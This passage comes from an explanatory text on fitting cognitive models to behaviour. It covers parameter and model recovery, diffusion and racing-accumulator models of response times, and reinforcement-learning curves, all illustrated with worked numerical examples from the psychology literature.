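
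$$P(\text{right} \mid c) = (1-\tau)\,\Phi + \tau\,(1-\Phi), \qquad \Phi = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c + \eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Where no such formula exists, the observer can simulate the agent's perception many times on each trial and count how often the agent decides on "right". But as Ostwald and colleagues point out, the resulting likelihood varies between runs even with the same data and parameters, which makes its peak harder to find.

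Approximate Bayesian computation doesn't require calculating the likelihood. To infer a coin's bias from seven heads in ten tosses, the observer picks a value of $p$ at random, simulates ten tosses, and keeps that $p$ only if the result is seven heads. After many repetitions, the values kept show how plausible each $p$ is given the data. If every $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the observer keeps one simulation in eleven on average. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the observer keeps one in 101, and for a long record of choices and response times, an exact match would almost never occur.

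The observer therefore compares summaries of the data, such as means and error rates, and accepts simulations that nearly match. Accepting anything from 68 to 72 heads keeps about one simulation in twenty, but makes the estimate slightly less precise. A poor summary can do more damage, because if it leaves out the feature of behaviour that depends on a parameter, no number of simulations will recover that parameter.

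Sometimes only summary statistics are available. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* fitted its models to the means, standard deviations and p-values reported for published experiments, because it had no record of what each bird did and when. With such a record, it could have used a likelihood.

A newer method is to train a neural network on simulations. The observer draws parameter values, simulates an agent with each, and trains the network to estimate the parameters from the behaviour, ideally with a range of uncertainty. Training takes a lot of computation and the observer must repeat it for each new model, but afterwards the network fits each new person almost instantly. This also makes recovery tests fast, because they consist of fitting many simulated people.

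The network's estimates are reliable only within the range its simulations cover. If an observer trains a network on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6 and then gives it 70 heads in 100 tosses, it would put $p$ at about 0.58 even if it had learned perfectly from its training, because no coin there had a bias above 0.6. Given 95 heads, a result that would almost never occur in training, it might produce any number. The same can happen if real participants do something that no simulated one did, such as pressing a key before the picture appears. The network still returns an estimate, and that estimate may look normal.

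Simulating from the estimate can expose the problem. A coin with a bias of 0.58 gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in a hundred attempts, so an observer who saw that many heads has reason to suspect the fit.

### Mental speed in over a million people

Older people respond more slowly in simple tasks. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists several possible reasons. Older people may process information more slowly, see less well, move more slowly, or be more cautious. The diffusion model has a separate parameter for each of the main possibilities. Drift rate measures how fast evidence accumulates, boundary separation (the distance between the thresholds) measures caution, and non-decision time covers everything outside the decision, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

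In *Mental speed across the life-span*, von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) estimated these parameters for close to 1.2 million people. Their data came from an online implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures into two categories by pressing a key. They reckoned that standard methods would have needed well over a year to fit the model to everyone, so they used neural networks trained on simulations instead.

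Average response times got longer from about the age of 20, as earlier studies had found. But drift rate rose until about 30, stayed high through middle age, and fell noticeably only after about 60. Caution increased from about 20 and non-decision time from about 15. In the model, therefore, the slowing for most of adult life comes from greater caution and slower processes such as movement. People of the same age varied greatly around these averages.

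Von Krause and colleagues found much the same pattern for drift rate when they controlled for demographics and experimental conditions. They acknowledge that they compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people over time. A 60-year-old in their data differs from a 20-year-old in generation as well as age, and 60-year-olds who take online tests may be unusual for their age.

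They used only one task, and the results for drift rate vary between tasks. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* reports correlations with age across a set of fast and slow tasks. Boundary separation rose with age in all of them (0.11 to 0.49), and so did non-decision time (0.13 to 0.62), but the correlations for drift rate ranged from −0.34 to 0.25. The increases in caution and non-decision time therefore look general, but the age at which mental speed declines may depend on the task.

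### Reading a recovery study

A recovery study usually reports the correlation between true and estimated values, but a correlation can't reveal bias. If every estimate were twice the true value, the correlation would still be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, which also shows whether recovery works in one part of the range and fails in another.

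In their slot machine example, they simulated 1,000 learners and found fairly good agreement overall between the true and estimated parameters. The estimates of $\beta$ were best when its true value lay between 1 and 10, and outside that range the estimates of $\alpha$ were also worse. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the learner chooses almost at random, so its choices carry little information about how it learns. When $\beta$ is very large, raising it further barely changes the learner's choices. If the machines' values differ by 0.6, a learner with $\beta = 20$ picks the worse machine about six times in a million, and one with $\beta = 40$ does so even less often.

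A correlation also depends on how widely the true values are spread. Suppose a procedure estimates learning rates with a random error of standard deviation 0.1. If the simulated learning rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between truth and estimate is about 0.94. If real people's learning rates all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, the same error gives a correlation of only 0.28. Someone who had seen only the first figure would wrongly expect to be able to rank these people by learning rate. The simulated values should therefore match the range found in the real data or, if there are no data yet, in earlier studies.

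The range matters a lot in the model of Ostwald and colleagues. Their formula is the same as the one for the coin and its unreliable reporter, with the agent's decision as the coin and its finger as the reporter, so neither $\sigma$ nor $\eta$ is identifiable at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.4$, a trial carries at most 4% of the information about $\sigma$ it would carry if the finger never slipped. Even if the observer knew $\tau$, they would need at least 25 times as many trials for the same precision, or 7,500 instead of the 300 that each participant completed.

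The participants were probably far from this. They chose correctly on 82.7% of trials on average, and an agent that slips on a fraction $\tau$ of trials can't expect to be right on more than $1 - \tau$ of them, so a typical participant's $\tau$ was at most about 0.17. We could therefore infer little about recovery for these participants from poor recovery at $\tau = 0.4$, and excellent recovery at $\tau = 0$ would make us too optimistic about it.

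Parameters can also trade off against each other. After a single payout, the slot machine learner's preference for the winning machine depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$. A learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$ chooses that machine next time with probability 0.62, and so does one with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 2$. Once their value estimates have settled near the true payout rates, however, the first chooses the better machine about 95% of the time and the second about 77%. In a short session, a fit that overestimates $\alpha$ will therefore tend to underestimate $\beta$.

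To detect a trade-off between parameters in the fitting, the observer simulates agents whose parameters are independent and checks whether the estimates are correlated. If they are, a similar correlation in real data may come from the fitting. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of how people learn melodies and found that participants with a higher estimated memory capacity tended to have a lower estimated search budget (a correlation of −0.24). They interpret this as a trade-off between memory and computation in people. A correlation that small could also arise if the fitting doesn't fully separate the two parameters, so the interpretation depends on how independent the estimates are in simulation.

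Zhou and colleagues measured recovery with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of true and estimated values, and found at least 0.56 for every parameter. A tau of 0.56 means that the estimates put two randomly chosen simulated learners in the right order 78% of the time. That is good enough to find trends in a group of 96 people but not to say much about any one of them. To test the model at the parameter values people show, they also simulated each participant with that person's fitted values and compared the simulated error rates with the real ones.

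Richer data can improve parameter recovery without any change to the task. Response times, for example, carry evidence about how close the options were in value, which a single choice doesn't show. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues tested their use in a two-step task, where each first option usually leads to one of two second choices but sometimes to the other, and the second choice may earn money. They compared a model of choices alone with one that added a diffusion process to account for response times. In the version with all the learning mechanisms, the addition raised the correlation between true and estimated values from 0.41 to 0.89 for learning rates and from 0.53 to 0.97 for the strength of habit.

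For one parameter, the sensitivity of the first choice to differences in value, the correlation was only 0.46. With 23 simulated data sets per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.73, so recovery of this parameter could be anywhere from useless to fairly good. The higher correlations may also overstate how well the method would work on real participants, because the simulated values were spread over the whole range that the fitting allowed, and real participants' values may cover much less of it.

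### Recovering the model

When several models compete, the observer also needs to know whether the comparison picks the right one. A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, so the usual criteria subtract a penalty. With $k$ parameters, $n$ observations and a maximum likelihood of $\hat L$, they are

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ln \hat L,$$

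and the model with the lowest score wins. For 1,000 choices, an extra parameter has to raise $\ln \hat L$ by more than 1 to improve the AIC, but by more than 3.45 to improve the BIC. One that makes the data ten times as probable raises it by 2.3, so the AIC would keep that parameter and the BIC would drop it.

In model recovery, the observer simulates data from every model, fits every model to each data set, and counts how often each model fits best. The counts form a confusion matrix, whose rows are the models that generated the data and whose columns are the models that fitted best. If recovery is perfect, all the counts fall on the diagonal.

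Wilson and Collins did this for five models of the slot machine task. The simplest presses keys at random, and the most complex combines learning from payouts with a habit of repeating choices. When the simulated learners were noisy, the BIC correctly identified the most complex model's data only 30% of the time, but always identified the random model's data.

For real data, the observer needs the reverse probability, which is the chance that the best-fitting model generated the data. Bayes' rule gives this from the confusion matrix, if each model is equally likely beforehand, and the ranking of the models reverses. When the complex model fitted best, it had generated the data 97% of the time, because data from the simpler models hardly ever looked like data from the complex one. When the random model fitted best, it had generated the data only 54% of the time, because noisy learners of every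 kind can look random. When Wilson and Collins raised all the inverse temperatures by 1, which made the learners less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues had to base a decision on such a matrix. Their full model has three mechanisms for revising or forgetting what the agent has learned: one responds to surprise, one makes beliefs about chosen options fade, and one does the same for unchosen options. Each of three simpler variants omits one mechanism. In simulation, when the full model had generated the data, the comparison often selected the variant without surprise or the variant without fading for chosen options. With the real participants, the BIC favoured the same two variants, while the AIC favoured the full model.

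They chose the full model on the grounds that data simulated from it are so often mistaken for data from the variants. The confusion matrix does make the BIC result weak evidence against the full model, but it isn't evidence for the full model. Only the AIC result supports it. They got similar results when they repeated their main analysis with the two variants, so their conclusions about response times don't depend much on the choice of model. However, it's still unclear which mechanisms people use to learn.

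In the melody study, the winning model stores reusable patterns in two libraries, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. It fitted 53 of the 96 participants best, and it was the true model for 76% of the simulated agents it fitted best. A single-library model fitted 21 participants best, but it was the true model for only 55% of the simulated agents it fitted best. The single-library model can behave like a model that never stores patterns or like one that merely repeats notes, depending on how strongly it reuses patterns. Zhou and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence for their claim about the group than for assigning a model to any one participant.

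### Simulated agents obey the model

Recovery tests the procedure under the most favourable conditions, because the simulated agents follow the fitted model exactly. Simulated agents that accumulate evidence would yield excellent estimates of drift rate even if people didn't accumulate evidence at all. Wilson and Collins therefore call successful recovery a best case, and add that the mind is probably far more complicated than any model of it.

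An observer can relax the assumption a little by simulating agents that break the model in a known way, though this protects only against departures the observer thinks of. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that chose between slot machines and preferred one side. Fitting a model without this preference recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly, because the model treated a steady bias as noise. Adding the preference to the model greatly improved both estimates.

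Some tasks allow a more direct check. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* warns that fitted parameters depend on the assumptions of their model, and describes an estimation task designed so that researchers can compute the learning rate on each trial without fitting a model. For instance, someone who predicts 50, sees 60 and then predicts 52 has moved a fifth of the way towards the outcome, so their learning rate on that trial is 0.2. If a fitted learning rate disagrees with the rates computed this way, the model needs changing.

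The observer can also simulate the fitted model and check whether it behaves like the real agents. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which the good option sometimes becomes the bad one. A model that merely repeats earlier choices fitted the data better than one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. But the repeating model's choices don't depend on rewards, so in simulation it never switched when the options changed places, while the learner that produced the data did.

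The full model in the two-step study failed a check of this kind despite high recovery figures, including a correlation of 0.98 for boundary separation. It predicted that people would respond faster when the options differed more in value, but they did so only at the second choice and hardly at all at the first. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues suspect that participants often made the first choice during the pause of more than three seconds before the options appeared. If so, the recorded time covers little more than pressing the key, and a boundary separation fitted to it partly measures something other than caution.

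## Latencies and errors: separating ability from caution

The diffusion model separates ability from caution by treating a quick choice between two responses as a noisy walk between two boundaries. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate it with random walks in *The Diffusion Decision Model* (2008). Suppose a walk starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 20 and moves one unit at a time, up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. The agent responds correctly if the walk reaches 20 and makes an error if it reaches 0. The walk ends in a correct response 98% of the time and takes 48 steps on average.

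A harder stimulus provides weaker evidence, which lowers the probability of a step up. If that probability falls to 0.55, the agent is right 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. If the agent then hurries, so that the scale runs only from 0 to 12 and the walk starts at 6, accuracy falls to 77% and the average walk takes 32 steps. Both changes cause more errors, but the harder stimulus slows the agent down and hurrying speeds it up.

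In the diffusion model itself, the steps are infinitely small. Over a short time $dt$, the evidence $x$ changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW,$$

where $v$ is the drift rate, $s$ is the noise scale, and $dW$ is a random increment with mean 0 and variance $dt$. The walk starts at $z$ and ends when it reaches 0 or $a$, so $a$ is the boundary separation. An unbiased agent starts halfway, at $z = a/2$. If $v$ and $s$ are both 0.1 and there are no boundaries, the evidence after half a second has moved 0.05 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. About a quarter of the time it is on the wrong side of its starting point, which is why agents with a positive drift rate still make errors.

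The response time is the time the walk takes plus the non-decision time $T_{er}$. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds.

### What each parameter does to response times

Response times have a long right tail because some walks take a long time to reach a boundary. Ratcliff and McKoon compare the fast end of the distribution (the 10th percentile) with the slow end (the 90th). When drift rate falls, the slow end typically moves about four times as far as the fast end. When the boundaries move apart, the slow end moves about twice as far. A longer non-decision time delays every response equally. The table illustrates each change with a 20-millisecond rise in the 10th percentile.

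| Change | Accuracy | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower drift rate | Falls | +20 ms | About +80 ms |
| Wider boundaries | Rises | +20 ms | About +40 ms |
| Longer non-decision time | Unchanged | +20 ms | +20 ms |

An agent may also favour one response, for example because that response is correct on most trials. The model can represent this by starting the walk nearer that response's boundary, which speeds up both its fast and slow responses. It can also add a constant to the drift rate in favour of that response, which mostly affects the slow ones. The fast end of the response-time distribution can therefore show which kind of bias an agent has.

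Since behaviour can't determine the noise scale $s$, observers fix it by convention, usually at 0.1. With $s = 1$, an agent with $v = 0.1$ and $a = 0.14$ would have $v = 1$ and $a = 1.4$, so two published drift rates are comparable only if they were estimated with the same noise scale.

The convention also assumes that everyone has the same amount of noise. Suppose an agent has $s = 0.05$, $v = 0.1$ and $a = 0.07$. An observer who fixes $s$ at 0.1 will estimate $v = 0.2$ and $a = 0.14$, and may conclude that the agent accumulates evidence twice as fast as one with $v = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, when it accumulates evidence at the same rate with half the noise. An outside measurement can remove the ambiguity, as the heart-rate monitor did for the dog. *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model* (Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes recent work by Nunez and colleagues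 that estimates the noise scale by tying the boundaries to external data such as brain signals.

### Three statistics, three parameters

For an unbiased agent whose parameters don't vary between trials, accuracy and the mean and variance of response time have simple formulas. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2018), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give them in compact form. Write $P$ for accuracy, $M$ for mean response time, $V$ for its variance, and $k$ for $va/2s^2$. Then

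$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2k}}, \qquad M = T_{er} + \frac{a}{2v}\tanh k, \qquad V = \frac{s^4}{v^4}\left(k \tanh k - \frac{k^2}{\cosh^2 k}\right).$$

With $s$ fixed, these are three equations in three unknowns. The EZ diffusion model solves them directly, without a search for the best fit. Let $L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. The first equation gives $L = 2k = va/s^2$, from which it follows that $\tanh k = 2P - 1$ and $1/\cosh^2 k = 4P(1-P)$. Substituting these into the other two equations gives, for accuracy above one half,

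$$v = s\left[\frac{L\left(P - \tfrac12 - P(1-P)L\right)}{V}\right]^{1/4}, \qquad a = \frac{s^2 L}{v}, \qquad T_{er} = M - \frac{a}{2v}(2P-1).$$

Suppose agent A is right 80.2% of the time, with a mean response time of 0.723 seconds and a variance of 0.112. Then $L = \ln(0.802/0.198) = 1.40$. The expression in round brackets is $0.302 - 0.222 = 0.080$, and multiplying it by $L$ gives 0.112. Dividing by the variance gives 1, so $v = 0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$. The boundary separation is $0.01 \times 1.40/0.10 = 0.14$. The mean decision time is $0.70 \times 0.604 = 0.42$ seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds for non-decision time.

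Agent B is right only 73.1% of the time, with a mean latency of 0.531 seconds and a variance of 0.0344. The same calculation gives $v = 0.10$, $a = 0.10$ and $T_{er} = 0.30$. The two agents have the same drift rate and non-decision time, so they differ only in caution.

The observer can also use the formulas to settle the comparison of Amy, Rich and George if the variance of their response times is known. Suppose it is 0.009 for Amy and 0.024 for Rich and George.

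| Participant | Accuracy | Mean (s) | Variance (s²) | $v$ | $a$ | $T_{er}$ (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.881 | 0.422 | 0.009 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Rich | 0.953 | 0.467 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| George | 0.953 | 0.517 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

All three are equally good at finding peas. Amy is less cautious than the others, and George takes 50 milliseconds longer than Rich on something other than the decision, such as pressing the key.

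The mean response time, which researchers usually study, affects only the estimate of $T_{er}$, not those of $v$ and $a$. If two agents are equally accurate but one's response times have a quarter of the variance of the other's, its drift rate is about 1.4 times as high.

This makes the formulas sensitive to stray responses. If one in a hundred of agent A's responses is a five-second lapse of attention, and accuracy stays the same, the variance rises to 0.292. The estimated drift rate then falls from 0.10 to 0.08, boundary separation rises from 0.14 to 0.18, and non-decision time falls from 0.30 seconds to 0.08. An observer using EZ should therefore look for outliers first.

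Perfect accuracy is another problem because it makes $L$ infinite. A common remedy is to pretend that the agent made half an error, which turns 50 correct responses out of 50 into an accuracy of 0.99 and 250 out of 250 into 0.998. If two such agents have the same variance, the one with 250 trials gets a drift rate 10% higher and a boundary separation 23% higher, only because it completed more trials. A better solution would be to make the task harder, so that the agent makes some errors.

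Unit errors can also distort the estimates. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, warns that converting a variance from milliseconds to seconds means dividing by a million. Dividing by a thousand instead makes every drift rate too low by a factor of about 5.6. For agent A, it would also give a non-decision time of about minus 13 seconds, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

### Fast and slow errors

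The EZ formulas assume that an agent's parameters are the same on every trial. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) point out that, under this assumption, the diffusion model wrongly predicts the same distribution of response times for errors and correct responses. In real data, errors are often slower than correct responses, and sometimes faster.

The full diffusion model accounts for slow errors by letting drift rate vary between trials, usually with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is $\eta$. Suppose an agent with $a = 0.14$ has a drift rate of 0.2 on half the trials and 0 on the other half. When the drift rate is 0.2, the agent makes 6% errors and decides in 0.31 seconds on average. When it is 0, the agent guesses and takes 0.49 seconds on average. Within each kind of trial, errors are as fast as correct responses. But most errors come from the zero-drift trials, which are slower,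 so incorrect decisions take 0.47 seconds on average and correct ones take 0.37.

Fast errors can come from a starting point that varies between trials, usually evenly over a range $s_z$. Suppose agent A starts half its walks a quarter of the way from the error boundary to the correct one, and the rest three quarters of the way. Most errors then come from walks that started close to the error boundary, so errors take 0.28 seconds on average, while correct decisions take 0.35.

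The full model also lets non-decision time vary over a range $s_t$. This mainly changes the fastest responses and has little effect on the overall spread. Ratcliff and McKoon give an example in which the decision time has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If non-decision time varies over a range of 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the response time rises only to 104 milliseconds.

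Estimating these extra parameters requires response times for errors as well as for correct responses. A common rule of thumb is that a usable estimate of the distribution of error response times requires about ten errors, so an agent that errs 5% of the time needs about 200 trials in each condition.

### When the simpler model works better

A more realistic model doesn't necessarily give better answers. In *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016) simulated experiments that compared two groups of people, and generated all the data with the full diffusion model. In separate sets of simulations, one group's average drift rate, boundary separation or non-decision time was higher by 0.5, 0.8 or 1.2 standard deviations. Each group had between 10 and 50 people, and each person completed 50, 100 or 200 trials.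 They repeated every combination 100 times, for a total of 4,500 experiments per set.

They estimated everyone's parameters with both the full model and the EZ formulas, and counted how often a t-test found a significant difference between the groups. The EZ formulas detected differences in drift rate and boundary separation more often than the full model, although EZ's assumptions were false for every simulated person. The two methods detected differences in non-decision time equally often. EZ also detected differences in drift rate more often in further simulations where people had biased starting points, which only the full model allowed for.

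This is probably because a few hundred trials in a single condition do not constrain the full model's six free parameters well. The fitted parameters partly reflect noise in the data, so the estimates vary more from person to person, which hides the difference between the groups. A failed search for the best fit seems a less likely explanation. When Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues used the same search to fit a diffusion model without the extra parameters, that model detected differences in drift rate almost exactly as often as the EZ formulas did.

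A biased estimate can still reveal a difference between groups. If a method made every drift rate 20% too low, the difference between the groups and the spread within them would both shrink by 20%, and the t-test would give the same result. The bias matters more to an observer who wants the drift rate itself. For the agent whose drift rate is 0.2 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, the EZ formulas applied to its correct responses give 0.074 instead of the true average of 0.10.

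The bias could also make two groups look different when their average drift rates are the same. If drift rate varies more between trials in one group, EZ will tend to estimate a lower drift rate for that group, and the observer may conclude that its members are less able. The simulations couldn't reveal this kind of false alarm, because both groups always had the same distribution of trial-to-trial variability.

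Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues limit their advice to simple experiments where the aim is to find a difference. They expect the full model to do better in experiments with several conditions, if the observer can assume most parameters are the same in all of them. For example, when easy and hard stimuli appear in random order, the agent can't set its caution to suit the difficulty before seeing the stimulus, so the observer can use one value of $a$ for both.

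Tejo, Meza and Marmolejo-Ramos (2025), in *Conditional GLMMs for reaction times in choice tasks*, model the times for each response as a walk towards a single boundary. The finishing times then follow an inverse Gaussian distribution, which ordinary regression software can fit while allowing for differences between people and between stimuli. The fitted mean and variance give a drift rate and a distance to the boundary. The method also works for more than two responses.

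However, it estimates the frequency of each response separately, so errors don't help to determine the drift rate. A walk to a single boundary at distance $d$ takes $d/v$ on average, with a variance of $s^2d/v^3$. If we apply these formulas to agents A and B, and allow for their non-decision time of 0.30 seconds, we get drift rates of 0.19 and 0.26, although both agents have $v = 0.10$. The estimates are too high because many of the walks that start in the wrong direction end at the error boundary, and these would otherwise have been among the slowest to reach the correct boundary. The error boundary is closer for agent B, so more of its walks end there. Srivastava and colleagues regard the single boundary as an approximation for agents who rarely make errors. For agents like A and B, it makes a difference in caution look like a difference in ability.

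### Racing accumulators

The linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote introduced in 2008, is the main alternative to the diffusion model. It has a separate accumulator for each possible response, so it can handle more than two. On each trial, every accumulator starts at a random level between 0 and $A$ and rises in a straight line, at a rate drawn from a normal distribution. The first to reach the threshold $b$ determines the response. "Ballistic" means that an accumulator rises without noise once it has started.

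An accumulator that starts at $q$ and rises at rate $r$ takes $(b - q)/r$ to reach the threshold $b$. If the threshold is 1 and the accumulator for the correct response starts at 0.2 and rises at 2 units a second, it finishes in 0.4 seconds. If the other accumulator starts at 0.4 and rises at 1 unit a second, it would need 0.6 seconds, so the agent responds correctly. On a trial where the second accumulator happens to rise at 1.8 units a second, it finishes first, in 0.33 seconds, and the agent makes an error.

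An able agent has a much higher average rate for the correct response than for the wrong one, and a cautious agent has a threshold far above the highest starting point, $A$. The model can produce both fast and slow errors without extra parameters. When the threshold is only just above $A$, a head start often decides which accumulator wins, and errors tend to be fast. When the threshold is much higher, the head start matters less. The wrong accumulator then wins mostly when the correct one is unusually slow, and since the wrong one's rate is usually low too, errors tend to be slow.

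Smith and Lilburn (2020) report in *Vision for the blind* that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator often make very similar predictions. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analysed the same data without knowing what the experimenters had changed, and analyses with either model usually identified the change. An observer who wants to know which of two agents is more cautious can therefore often use either model. But all errors in the basic diffusion model come from noise during the decision, whereas none do in the linear ballistic accumulator. Since both models can fit the same data well, the observer can't infer from a good fit how noisy the accumulation is.

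### Whether these models can be wrong

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) argued in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that general versions of both models can fit any data. The models can be falsified only if researchers restrict the form of the distributions of rates and other quantities, for example by requiring rates to be normally distributed.

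The simplest case is an accumulator without noise that always starts at 0 and has a threshold of 1. To produce decision times of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, it needs rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.25. If the rates may have any distribution, the observer can choose a rate for each decision time and match the distribution of times exactly. On error trials, the observer can also match the response by giving the wrong response's accumulator the required rate and setting the other's rate to zero, so the model only restates the data as rates. If the rates must be normally distributed, however, the reciprocals of the decision times must be too, and real data could contradict that.

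In one reply, *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) object to treating the diffusion model as a special case of such general models. In a deterministic growth model, evidence grows without noise during a trial, so all variation in response times has to come from differences between trials. In the diffusion model, noise during the trial can produce the variation by itself. Agent A's response times, for example, have a variance of 0.112 without any differences between trials. This noise leaves the observer much less freedom, because the way it spreads out the response times depends only on $v$, $a$ and $s$.

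*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) accepts that an infinitely flexible model could fit anything, but says that this is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century. It also accepts that some of the models' assumptions need more scrutiny. The models that researchers compare make specific assumptions about variability. For example, in *A Comparison of Sequential Sampling Models for Two-Choice Reaction Time*, Ratcliff and Smith (2004) added such assumptions to all four models they fitted to three experiments.

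The replies show that data could contradict the models researchers actually use. Ratcliff and McKoon's model, for example, would fit poorly if harder stimuli delayed the fastest responses as much as the slowest. But Jones and Dzhafarov's argument still matters for interpreting the parameters. A good fit supports the accumulation process and the assumed distributions together, and few researchers have an independent reason to believe that rates are normally distributed.

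Comparing conditions can provide a test that doesn't depend on the distribution of rates. If instructions to be careful raise the noiseless accumulator's threshold from 1 to 2 and don't change its rates, every percentile of decision time must double. The test assumes that the instructions affect only the threshold, but Smith and Lilburn cite several studies in which instructions to respond quickly also lowered the estimated drift rate.

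### Dividing the rest of the response time

Both models combine seeing the stimulus, selecting the key and pressing it into a single non-decision time. In 1969, Saul Sternberg published the additive-factors method for identifying separate stages within a response. The experimenter changes how long the stages take, rather than adding or removing a stage as in Donders's subtraction method. If each stage begins when the previous one ends, and two manipulations affect different stages, their effects on mean response time should add up.

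Suppose dimming the pictures slows Amy by 50 milliseconds and swapping the two keys slows her by 80. If doing both slows her by 130, the two manipulations probably affect different stages. If it slows her by 170, they probably affect at least one stage in common. Smith and Lilburn describe a 1977 study in which Shwartz and colleagues used this method on two-choice tasks. Shwartz and colleagues found that the brightness of a stimulus affects how people encode it, while whether stimuli and responses are paired naturally or awkwardly affects how people select the response. The method measures how much a manipulation lengthens a stage, but not how long the stage takes in total.

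The diffusion model shows why the method can work and how it can fail. Drift rate and boundary separation both affect the decision, and their effects on its duration are not additive. Lowering the drift rate from 0.2 to 0.1 slows the decision by 41 milliseconds when the boundary separation $a$ is 0.10, and by 113 milliseconds when $a$ is 0.14. So the method would correctly place both parameters in the same stage.

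Suppose an agent has a drift rate of 0.3 and a boundary separation of 0.20. Two manipulations, perhaps a fine for errors and an instruction to be careful, each widen the boundaries by 0.04. Each alone slows the decision by about 68 milliseconds, and both together slow it by 135. Their effects add up almost exactly, although both act on the same parameter of the same stage. Additive effects are therefore weaker evidence for separate stages than they seem. A change in caution can also distort the comparison directly, for instance if Amy becomes more careful when the pictures are dim, so the observer has to check accuracy as well.

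The method also fails if stages overlap. In McClelland's 1979 cascade model, each stage starts on the partial results of the one before it, so the response time isn't a sum of separate durations. Smith and Lilburn argue that something similar happens when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. The visual system combines information over about 100 milliseconds or less for spots of light, but over about 450 milliseconds in one study of moving dots. The evidence may therefore keep getting stronger after the decision has begun. The standard diffusion model assumes that the evidence reaches full strength all at once, so its estimate of non-decision time may include part of this build-up. When Smith and Lilburn reanalysed data on moving dots, a model in which the evidence strengthens gradually gave a better overall fit.

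### Boundaries that move during a decision

Some agents may settle for less evidence as a trial goes on. This makes sense if some stimuli are so hard that waiting is pointless. Rasanan and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people do this. One sign would be more errors among slow responses than fast ones, because a diffusion model with fixed boundaries and no variation between trials predicts the same accuracy for both. But drift rates that vary between trials also produce slow errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that an agent is settling for less evidence.

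Models with falling boundaries have been hard to fit because the boundary parameters trade off against non-decision time, $T_{er}$. Suppose each boundary is $\theta/(1 + \lambda t)$ from the starting point after $t$ seconds of deciding. An agent with $\theta = 0.10$, $\lambda = 1$ and $T_{er} = 0.30$ that responds after 0.8 seconds has been deciding for 0.5 seconds, and its boundary has fallen to 0.067. An agent with $\theta = 0.111$, $\lambda = 1.11$ and $T_{er} = 0.20$ has been deciding for 0.6 seconds by then, and its boundary has also fallen to 0.067. The two boundaries match at every response time from 0.3 seconds onwards. The second agent starts accumulating evidence 0.1 seconds earlier, so the two aren't observationally equivalent, but they can be hard to tell apart in a short session.

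Rasanan and colleagues add a rough measurement of non-decision time on each trial, derived from electrical recordings of brain activity. In simulations, even noisy measurements made estimates of the boundary parameters much more reliable. In two existing datasets on perceptual decisions, the measurements also improved the model's fit to behaviour.

The benefit depends on whether the recordings capture the right stretch of time. Random measurement errors partly average out over many trials, but a consistent error doesn't. If every measurement in the example were a tenth of a second too short, the observer could mistake the first agent for the second, and overestimate both how much evidence it requires at the start and how quickly that requirement falls.

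## Learning curves: rates of learning and forgetting

The diffusion model describes an agent whose ability stays the same throughout a session. An agent that is still learning improves from trial to trial, and its learning curve is evidence about how fast it learns. The curve also depends on how the agent turns what it has learned into choices, so the observer has to separate this effect from the speed of learning.

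Take the slot machine learner again, with learning rate $\alpha$ and inverse temperature $\beta$. Suppose one machine always pays 1 and the other never pays. After $n$ rewards, the value of the good machine is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$ and the value of the other is still 0, so the learner chooses the good machine with probability

$$P_n = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]}}.$$

The table gives this probability for three learners. In the last column, the good machine has paid out many times and then fails to pay once.

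| Learner | After 1 reward | After 2 | After many | After many, then a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 5$ | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 5$ | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

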